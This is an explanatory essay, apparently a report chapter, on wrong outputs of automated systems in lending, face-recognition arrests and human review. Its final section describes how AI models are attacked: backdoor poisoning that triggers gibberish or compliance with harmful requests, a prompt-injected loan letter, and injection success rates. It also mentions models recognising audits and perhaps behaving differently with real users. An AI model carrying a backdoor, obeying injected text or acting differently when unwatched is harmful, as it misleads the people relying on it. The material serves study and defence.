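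A thin file can lead to a refusal even if everything in it is true and favourable. A lender that knows little about someone has to rely more on the average for similar applicants:

estimate = w × risk suggested by the file + (1 − w) × average risk

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of information in the file. In Blattner and Nelson's model, w = h ÷ (h + h₀), where h is 1 divided by the variance of the noise in the information, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of applicants' true risks. They apply the formula to a transformed version of the risk, but this example uses percentages for simplicity. Suppose two applicants' files both suggest a 4% risk, the average risk is 15%, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. The lender approves the applicant with a thick file (w = 0.8), whose estimate is 6.2%, and refuses the one with a thin file (w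 = 0.4), whose estimate is 10.6%.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They count a refusal as mistaken only if the applicant's true risk was low enough to qualify. The 88 people with a 12% risk don't count under this definition, because a lender that knew their true risk would still refuse them. The rate of mistaken refusals was 9.7% for minority applicants and 3.2% for others. Noise also produced mistaken approvals, at rates of 14.1% for minority applicants and 2.7% for others.

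If minority applicants' scores were as precise as other people's, the model predicts that their approval rate would rise from 37% to 45%, closing about half of the gap with other applicants, and their mistaken refusals would fall to 6.0%. Low-income applicants' approval rate would rise by less than one percentage point. Their mistaken refusals would increase from 6.2% to 8.6%, while their mistaken approvals would fall from 9.9% to 5.5%. These predictions depend on simplifying assumptions, such as perfect competition between lenders. The AUC gaps are firmer evidence because they don't depend on those assumptions.

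The problem can also perpetuate itself. Someone who can't get a mortgage doesn't build up a record of paying one, so the next lender has just as little information about them.

### Wrong files and wrong scores

Other applicants have plenty of information on file, but some of it is wrong. Equifax, a nationwide US credit bureau, handles about 765,000 disputes a month over the contents of its files, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending. The number of disputes is a poor guide to the number of errors, because some disputes are unfounded and many people never check their files.

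A credit score can be wrong even when the person's credit file is accurate. On 17 March 2022, Equifax introduced test code into a live system that calculated credit scores. The system then calculated some facts, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, as of a fixed date instead of the current one. By the time Equifax corrected the fault on 8 April, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

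The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms, but it did not establish how many were refused a loan as a result. That number depends on how many people had scores close to a lender's threshold. If a lender requires a score of 660, a score that is 10 points too low would disqualify someone who should have 665 but not someone who should have 750.

Equifax's errors occurred without an attack and were hard for the victims to detect. A person who checked their credit file might have found every entry correct, because the fault was in how the score was calculated. Applying to a different lender might not have helped, since many lenders buy scores from the same bureau.

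People who find a mistake in their file have a legal right to a free investigation, normally within 30 days. But the CFPB found that in most cases Equifax forwarded the dispute to the company that had supplied the information and accepted its answer without review, even when the consumer had sent documents that contradicted it. Some information that Equifax had deleted as wrong later reappeared. In March 2022 another coding error added duplicate entries for disputed debts to 46,400 files, and Equifax did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

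The CFPB announced in January 2025 that Equifax had agreed to pay $15 million. The order covers both the score fault and the handling of disputes, and Equifax accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

### Language models as loan officers

Credit scores usually come from statistical models built for that purpose. Researchers have recently tested whether general language models, which learn from large amounts of text, would make fair lending decisions. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) acknowledges that lenders do not normally let such models decide on loans directly, so these tests are partly a warning about the future.

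Researchers usually test for racial bias by submitting applications that are financially identical but differ in some sign of the applicant's race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* did this with several models that anyone can download. On average, the models were less likely to approve minority applicants or offered them worse terms, and the gaps were larger than those in historical lending data. A technical correction reduced the average gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants by about a third, and by up to 70% in the worst cases.

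*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real US mortgage applications and changed the neighbourhood from mainly white to mainly minority. Four open models made 267,936 evaluations under four sets of instructions. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the disparities between neighbourhoods and sometimes increased them. Across the models, such instructions widened the gap in how often they gave "Other" as the reason for a refusal, a reason that leaves an applicant with nothing specific to challenge. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this.

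Results also depend heavily on how researchers build the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. When the models rated applicants one at a time, minority applicants had a small advantage, about half what an earlier benchmark had reported. When the models ranked loan applicants side by side, the results were too imprecise to rule out a penalty for minorities. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic effect did. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so they might behave differently with real customers.

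A test can also miss bias that has not yet changed a decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) therefore makes a model answer with a single letter, for approval or denial, and records how strongly the model prefers one to the other. If a model approves two applicants who differ only in name, but prefers approval less strongly for the one with a Black-sounding name, a stricter lender might refuse only that applicant.

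These experiments can show that a model treats similar applicants differently, which is a good reason not to let it decide on loans, but they can't measure its accuracy because nobody knows whether the applicants in the test would have repaid. *Hidden in the Reasons* found that the models' reasons matched real lenders' decisions poorly, but those lenders also wrongly refuse loans, so agreeing with them would not prove that a model was right.

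### Three different complaints

A refused applicant may complain that the prediction was wrong, that the model's errors disproportionately affect people like them, or that the prediction was right but the lender used it unfairly. People often treat these complaints as one, although each needs different evidence and has different remedies.

**The prediction was wrong.** This is an accuracy problem. Examples include Equifax's faulty scores and an estimate based on somebody else's debt. The remedies are better data and better testing. But it is hard to prove that an estimate was wrong for one person unless there is an identifiable mistake behind it. If a model gives someone a 12% chance of default and they would have repaid, that does not show the model was wrong, just as a dry day does not disprove a forecast of a 12% chance of rain. Without an identifiable mistake, showing that the model was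 wrong requires results for many similar people.

**The errors fall more on one group.** OWASP treats this as a correctness problem because it counts impartiality as part of a model's correctness. Blattner and Nelson's results partly support that view. Minority applicants received more mistaken refusals partly because their scores were noisier, and more precise information would reduce those errors.

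Unequal errors can also come from estimates that are right for everybody. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply to a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. In each group, a perfectly calibrated model estimates a 4% risk for some people and 12% for the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 4%, approved | 800 | 500 |
| Risk of 12%, refused | 200 | 500 |
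| People who would repay | 944 | 920 |
| People who would repay but are refused | 176 | 440 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 19% | 48% |

The lender refuses 48% of the good borrowers in group B but only 19% of those in group A, although it uses the same threshold for both and every estimate is right. To equalize these rates without new information, it would have to lend at a loss to some people in group B or turn away profitable customers in group A. The lender can't decide whether to do so by calculating the same risks more carefully, because that is a question about fairness.

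Auditors often compare approval rates instead. The "adverse impact ratio" divides one group's approval rate by another's, which gives 50% ÷ 80%, or 0.625, in this example. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) discusses the limits of the usual tests. The ratio alone cannot distinguish a biased model from a real difference in risk. Auditors may try to correct for this by using a regression to compare applicants with similar finances, but a lender's model may use thousands of variables that the auditor doesn't have. A regression can also detect, at best, the direct effect of race or gender, and many lending models don't use either explicitly.

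In the mortgage data, minority and non-minority borrowers near the threshold had almost the same default rate, which suggests that lenders held both groups to the same standard. The estimates are imprecise, so the true rates could differ by several percentage points. Even if the standard was the same, lenders mistakenly refused minority applicants three times as often as other applicants.

**The prediction was right but its use was unfair.** Of 100 applicants with a 12% risk of default, the 88 who would repay could make this complaint. The lender estimated their risk correctly, then refused them because the other 12 would default. All credit scoring works this way to some extent. It assumes that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics, according to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

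The lender has a reasonable defence. It can't identify the 12, and if it lends to all 100, someone has to cover the loss, perhaps other customers through higher interest rates. Defaulting also harms the borrower. But a characteristic may predict default partly because of earlier unfairness. If lenders used to refuse people from a certain district, its residents may now have little credit history and less wealth, and a model that accurately reflects this disadvantage will help prolong it.

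Lawmakers have banned some predictions regardless of their accuracy. German law bans credit scores based only on a person's address, and US law prohibits the use of race. Such bans do not necessarily reduce accuracy much. When Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for minority applicants, its AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.840 for the model that ignored group membership.

Calling an unfair use inaccurate fits the broad sense of accuracy, because a lender's job includes treating people fairly, but it makes the word less useful. An engineer who hears that a model is inaccurate will look for better data, which will not help if the estimates are already right.

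### What a refused applicant can demand

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

The SCHUFA case concerned who has to explain an automated loan refusal. A lender refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision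 if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that a poor score almost always leads to a refusal.

Otherwise applicants would have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score and the lender would not have known how to. Where a national law authorises this kind of scoring, that law must require the company to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies. It must also let applicants give their side, challenge the decision and have a human being intervene. The ruling may not apply where a lender treats the score as only one consideration among several.

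CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains what applicants are entitled to know, in a case against the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, although the information she later received suggested that her credit was very good. The assessor must describe the procedure it actually used, so that applicants can understand which of their data it used and how. It might, for example, explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

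An explanation of this kind would help someone whose file contains another person's debt. Someone with little credit history might also learn from it that a longer one would have changed the result. It would do little for someone whose risk was correctly estimated at 12%, because they have no error to point to and can't prove that they would have repaid.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, lenders that use AI in any part of a credit decision must still give those reasons. CFPB withdrew the circular, and another on the proper use of sample refusal forms, on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.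 This removed its official interpretation, but lenders must still give reasons because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation. A refusal that gives only "Other" as its reason, like some of those in the language-model tests, would hardly satisfy that duty.

US law now gives applicants fewer ways to challenge errors that fall more on one group. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. A new rule removed the test from 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that these words do not refer to a policy's effects. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects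 that this contradicts 50 years of consistent decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. KPMG (2026) notes that the change does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on unintentional discrimination. What an applicant can challenge therefore depends more than before on the type of loan and the state they live in.

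## When do human checks catch a wrong output, and when do they miss it?

Police face recognition is one of the few uses of AI where wrong outputs come to light and lawsuits reveal how people handled them. This is because a person accused of a crime in a city they have never visited can often prove that they were somewhere else, while a borrower who is refused a loan can't prove that they would have repaid it. In principle, several people can stop a wrong match from becoming an arrest, including the investigating officer, any witness and the judge who signs the warrant, but in several recent US cases none of them did.

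### Searching a database of faces

A facial recognition search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the template of every photo in a database. It gives each photo a similarity score and returns the photos that score highest.

Very rare mistakes add up because a single search involves so many comparisons. Suppose a database contains a million faces, none of them the culprit's, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match. Then

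expected false matches = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The second calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. Real databases can be much larger. FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. At the same false-match rate, a search of FACES would return 38 or 39 wrong images on average.

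If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the investigator usually can't know whether he is in it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the culprit is among the million faces, and the software finds him 90% of the time when he is. A hundred searches would produce 45 correct matches and about 100 false ones, so only 31% of the matches would be correct. With a database the size of FACES, a hundred searches would produce 90 correct matches and about 3,850 false ones even if the culprit were always in it, so only 2% would be correct.

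Raising the threshold for a match would remove many false matches but also miss more culprits. Some systems instead return a list of the most similar faces, however dissimilar they are, and on a list of 20 different people, at least 19 are innocent.

The similarity score doesn't solve this problem. It measures only how close two templates are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the photos show the same person. That chance also depends on how often innocent people score that high, how many faces the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them.

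The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests facial recognition software. In 2018 it reported that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014, and the leading products have improved since. But the 0.2% covers only searches for people who were in the database, using fairly good photographs. It doesn't measure how often a search points to an innocent person when the culprit isn't in the database. NIST also found in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others, so an average rate can badly understate the risk to a particular suspect.

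Surveillance pictures are harder to match than mugshots or driving-licence photos, which show people facing the camera in good light. A distant camera may capture few pixels between the eyes, and shadows or a turned head hide features used in the template. The template then distinguishes the culprit less clearly from people who look like him, so his own photo may score lower than a stranger's.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

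In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police wrongly arrested Robert Dillon for the crime. The account below comes from the ACLU's complaint on his behalf, so it contains his allegations, not a court's findings.

An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. This added glare and lost detail, and the man's face was already partly in shadow and turned away. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office appears to have used these photographs for a facial recognition search. He reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features," but did not say how many other candidates the software had returned or how they had scored.

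The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that described results from the FACES system as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to determine identity themselves. But the rule didn't specify what evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant, or how to judge whether a photo was good enough to search with.

The investigating officer did in fact carry out several checks:

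| Check | Result | Use in the warrant application |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with the restaurant manager | The suspect was a regular customer | Omitted |
| Phone call to Dillon | He denied it, said he had never been to the city and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Omitted |
| Photo lineup shown to the manager | She picked Dillon and said she was "100%" sure | Included |
| Licence-plate readers | Neither of Dillon's vehicles appeared in the county over three days | Omitted |

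Three of the four results counted against the match. The strongest was the distance, since a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant. The other two could more easily be true of a guilty man, who might deny the crime and whose car might avoid the plate readers. Of the four results, the officer included only the lineup in the warrant application, along with the 93% match. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail and months facing prosecution before prosecutors dropped the charges.

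The police could easily have made other checks. The suspect seems to have ordered online, so McDonald's might have had his name or payment details. Older footage might have shown the regular customer's face more clearly. The police never showed a photograph to the girl, the only person known to have spoken with the man. They had time for these checks, since the file contains no entries for the six months before the officer applied for the warrant.

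The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has made similar mistakes in its own cases. According to the ACLU, it had Jalil Richardson extradited from Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft after a wrong facial recognition match, and he spent nearly three months in jail. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), apparently about the same man, reports more than 50 days.

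### Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, to a series of bank frauds. She said she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Fraud investigators routinely use such records, and checking them before the arrest could have spared her months in jail. In September 2026 she sued the city and a detective for $10 million.

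Reports differ on where Lipps was jailed and for how long. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) says she was in jail for six months. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) says Lipps spent months in the Cass County Jail in Fargo. The Korea Daily's *AI facial recognition* (2026) says police arrested her in July 2025, she spent months in a Tennessee jail before her extradition, and she was released on Christmas Eve. Those dates imply 146 to 176 days in jail, or roughly five to six months.

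Lipps's lawyers argue that the police relied on a possible lead without verifying it properly. In March 2026, Fargo's police chief at the time admitted errors in the investigation. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, citing the continuing investigation.

In a Kentucky case, the software's own results should have caused doubt. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer searched with a picture from the bank's camera, and the software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. At least one of these matches had to be wrong, and the men looked very different, according to Osorio's lawsuit. This account comes from a newsletter's summary of the lawsuit, *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026). The summary doesn't explain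 why Kilmer chose Osorio.

Osorio's complaint says Florence police policy allows officers to use face recognition only for leads, not to establish identity on its own. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a sample policy with a similar limit, under which a match alone does not establish probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. Officers did not check whether Osorio had been at the bank. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been there.

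On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects US officials from being sued unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case continue, so nobody has yet found him liable.

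Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that a judge would have refused Osorio's warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant usually sees only what the officer includes in the application. In Dillon's case, the application included a match and a witness who seemed to confirm it. Requiring a judge's approval adds little protection if the officer can leave out evidence that would change the judge's mind.

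These were all ordinary errors; nobody had tampered with the software. Written rules were not enough to prevent them. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the complaint in a lawsuit over another arrest, in Reno, Nevada, says the officer testified in January 2026 that a face match required corroboration and that he had none.

### When a second opinion repeats the error

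The software's match largely determined the result of Dillon's lineup, even though the lineup looked like independent evidence. The software had searched for faces similar to the culprit's, so an innocent man it picked was likely to look like the culprit. The police then added photos of five people chosen because they resembled Dillon. These five probably looked less like the culprit than Dillon did, so a witness comparing the photos would tend to choose him.

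In the earlier example, 100 searches returned 45 correct matches and 100 false ones. Suppose police put everyone the software returns into a lineup, and witnesses pick out 80% of the culprits, or 36 people. If they also pick only 10% of the innocent suspects, there are 10 wrong identifications, and 78% of the people they pick are guilty. But if the innocent suspects look so much like the culprits that witnesses pick 60% of them, there are 60 wrong identifications, and only 37.5% of the people they pick are guilty, barely more than the 31% before the lineup.

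The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the US that followed a false face match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup. The 15 cases show how human checks fail but not how often, because an officer who rejects a false match rarely creates a record the public can see.

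Automation bias and anchoring make such failures more likely. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is a tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, whether it comes from a person or a machine. An officer who starts with a "93% match" may be subject to both. Dillon recalls that on the day the match arrived, the officer told him by phone that he was "convinced" it was Dillon.

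Comparing unfamiliar faces is also difficult even when nothing biases the person comparing them. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people a photo and a list of similar faces chosen by software, and asked whether the same person was on the list. Untrained students were wrong about half the time, and passport officers who used such software at work did no better. Specialist facial examiners were right about 20 percentage points more often, but still made many mistakes. So training can help, but experience of the job alone may not.

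Expertise doesn't remove automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
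| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on cases where the AI was right would therefore not find out which of them could catch an error.

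### When does review improve decisions?

Reviewers can also change correct outputs into wrong ones. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs and introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces the error rate to 6.8%. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.5%, because nearly all the outputs were already correct and the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix.

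*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

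Even a reviewer who raises the error rate may be worth having if the errors they catch would have put innocent people in jail. In face recognition, the share of wrong outputs may also be very high. If 69% of matches are false, as in the example above, the reviewer would reduce the error rate to about 35%, which is still far too high for making arrests. The investigator needs other evidence as well as a closer look at the faces.

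### Cancelled visas and home-care hours

The UK government relied on human review of this kind when it cancelled the visas of people it suspected of cheating in English tests. In 2014 a BBC documentary showed impostors sitting the tests for visa applicants. The testing company, ETS, then used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice on tests taken under different names, and two listeners reviewed the matches. ETS classed 97% of some 58,000 UK tests from 2011 to 2014 as suspicious (58% as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable"), according to a 2019 investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The questionable tests often came from centres with many invalid results.

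A figure of 97% should have prompted a check of the method. It could mean that cheating was almost universal or that the method flagged too many people, and the listeners couldn't tell which by reviewing more recordings in the same way. Like Dillon's witness, they were comparing things that software had already selected for being similar. They also couldn't detect a recording filed under the wrong name, because two voices can match perfectly even when neither belongs to the accused. The Home Office, which cancelled the visas, lacked the expertise to validate the results and didn't get an expert opinion before it began acting on them.

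Nobody knows how many of the accusations were wrong, but it may have been a minority. An immigration tribunal ruled in 2022 that the evidence was generally strong enough to require an answer from anyone it implicated. By March 2019, about 3,600 people had won appeals, out of 12,500 appeals in total, but some may have won for reasons unrelated to whether they had cheated.

In Arkansas, nurses collected the information for a formula's decisions about home care but couldn't correct the results. The state gives some disabled people help at home with washing, eating and other daily tasks. Until 2016, the nurses who assessed them could use their own judgement about how many hours of help they needed. A formula then took over that decision, and the nurses only supplied the answers to its questions. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who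 has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who visited her and saw her condition could not change the number.

Some of the cuts reflected how the formula was meant to work, but others were mistakes. People who had lost hours sued, and the court case revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. This error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The software company had also left out a part of the formula that dealt with diabetes. A nurse on a home visit could not have found either fault without comparing the software with the formula it was supposed to follow.

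### What a useful check needs

A check is most useful when its result doesn't depend on the output it is checking. Bank records, phone locations and plate readers can contradict a face match because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like. Showing the same two pictures to another officer could catch a careless mistake, but not one that happened because two people really do look alike. If the only option is a second opinion on the faces, the reviewer should form it before seeing the software's score, which would at least keep the score from influencing that opinion.

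Reviewers also need time, but time alone is not enough, as the six idle months in Dillon's case show. How much they need depends on the decision. A detective can wait a day for bank records, while the person behind the wheel of an automated car may have a second or two.

Authority to overrule the system matters just as much. The Arkansas nurses had the relevant knowledge but couldn't change the result. The Jacksonville Beach officer could have dropped Dillon as a suspect but didn't. A rule that treats a match as "only a lead" leaves that decision to the person who may already be convinced the match is right. A stricter rule could forbid officers to apply for a warrant without independent evidence, and require them to disclose the quality of the picture, the other candidates and anything that contradicts the match. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches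 in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

Some errors will get past any reviewer, so the person affected needs a quick way to challenge the result and access to the evidence against them. The ACLU describes the case of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a search with a poor photograph. He said the match was false, but he couldn't get enough information about the system before his trial to challenge it. Lipps had the evidence that cleared her, but it took months to get her out of jail.

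A successful challenge should also correct the records and reach the people who made the mistake. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes "Nick", whose wrongful arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office cost him $45,000 and led to a court order separating him from his daughter. A judge ordered the record of his case expunged, but a police report survived. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy who arrested him is not on the local list of unreliable officers.

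## Why is an attack that changes a model's behaviour an accuracy problem?

A false match by face-recognition software, which nobody had attacked, helped put Robert Dillon in jail for a night. If an attacker had caused the match, the output and the harm to him would have been the same. This is the basic reason to treat attacks on a model's behaviour as accuracy problems, as OWASP does.

The term "accuracy problem" fits some attacks better than others. Evasion mostly exploits errors that a model already makes on inputs close to those it gets right. Poisoning creates new errors, and prompt injection diverts a model to a different task. Some attacks produce no wrong output.

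### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer or accept any. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* gives the example of a picture of a panda that a model classifies as a gibbon. A spammer might word an email so that a filter lets it through but the reader still gets the same message. In the loan example, the attacker changes an application, and the lender approves somebody who will default.

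*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) traces research on attacks against learned models back to 2004. Interest grew after 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described changes to images that were so small a person might not see them, but that still made a model misclassify the images. Researchers call such inputs "adversarial examples".

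Attackers can also alter physical objects, such as road signs. The changes are often visible but look harmless, such as a small sticker. They have to work despite the noise a camera adds.

### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data or the model, and the model later produces wrong outputs. If someone changed a lender's old records so that many defaulters appeared to have repaid, a model trained on those records would underestimate the risk of lending. The lender's engineers might notice this by testing the model on unaltered records.

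A backdoor is harder to notice. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then it does what the attacker wants. A test set that doesn't contain the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Large language models are exposed to this risk because they learn from the public web, where anyone can post text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

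Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents of that average length were enough. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

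The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack.

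The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply with them when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned without poison, so its accuracy rate did not reveal the attack.

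These experiments undermine the idea that larger training sets make poisoning harder, but they do not show that 250 documents could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses.

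### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads. This works because the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents all reach the model as text, so the model can treat a sentence that engineers intended as data as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts them in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

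Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise the letters that applicants send with their loan applications. One letter contains an instruction to describe the applicant as reliable, and the model does so, although the letter gives no evidence that they are. The summary is wrong for the loan officer's purposes. If the model can also send emails or approve payments, the wrong output may be an action.

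The OWASP AI Exchange separates this attack from evasion because the attacker supplies instructions instead of misleading data. The model may interpret every sentence correctly and carry out the instruction well, but its error is following the letter writer's instruction instead of the bank's.

The best public figures on how often such attacks succeed come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of a new model. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), prompt injection in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and the attacker adapted the attacks in response to the model's behaviour.

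It matters a great deal what a rate like 0.41% counts. If it were the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and all attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 56%

If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. The real share would be lower, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others and successes would cluster in those. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, even a persistent attacker would almost always fail.

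Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since released two newer versions, the latest in November 2026.

Comparing companies is harder. In early 2026, Anthropic gave separate attack success rates for four kinds of use, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but didn't show how attack success changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving the success rates themselves. A buyer could not tell from these documents which company's model was hardest to attack.

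### Risk under attack

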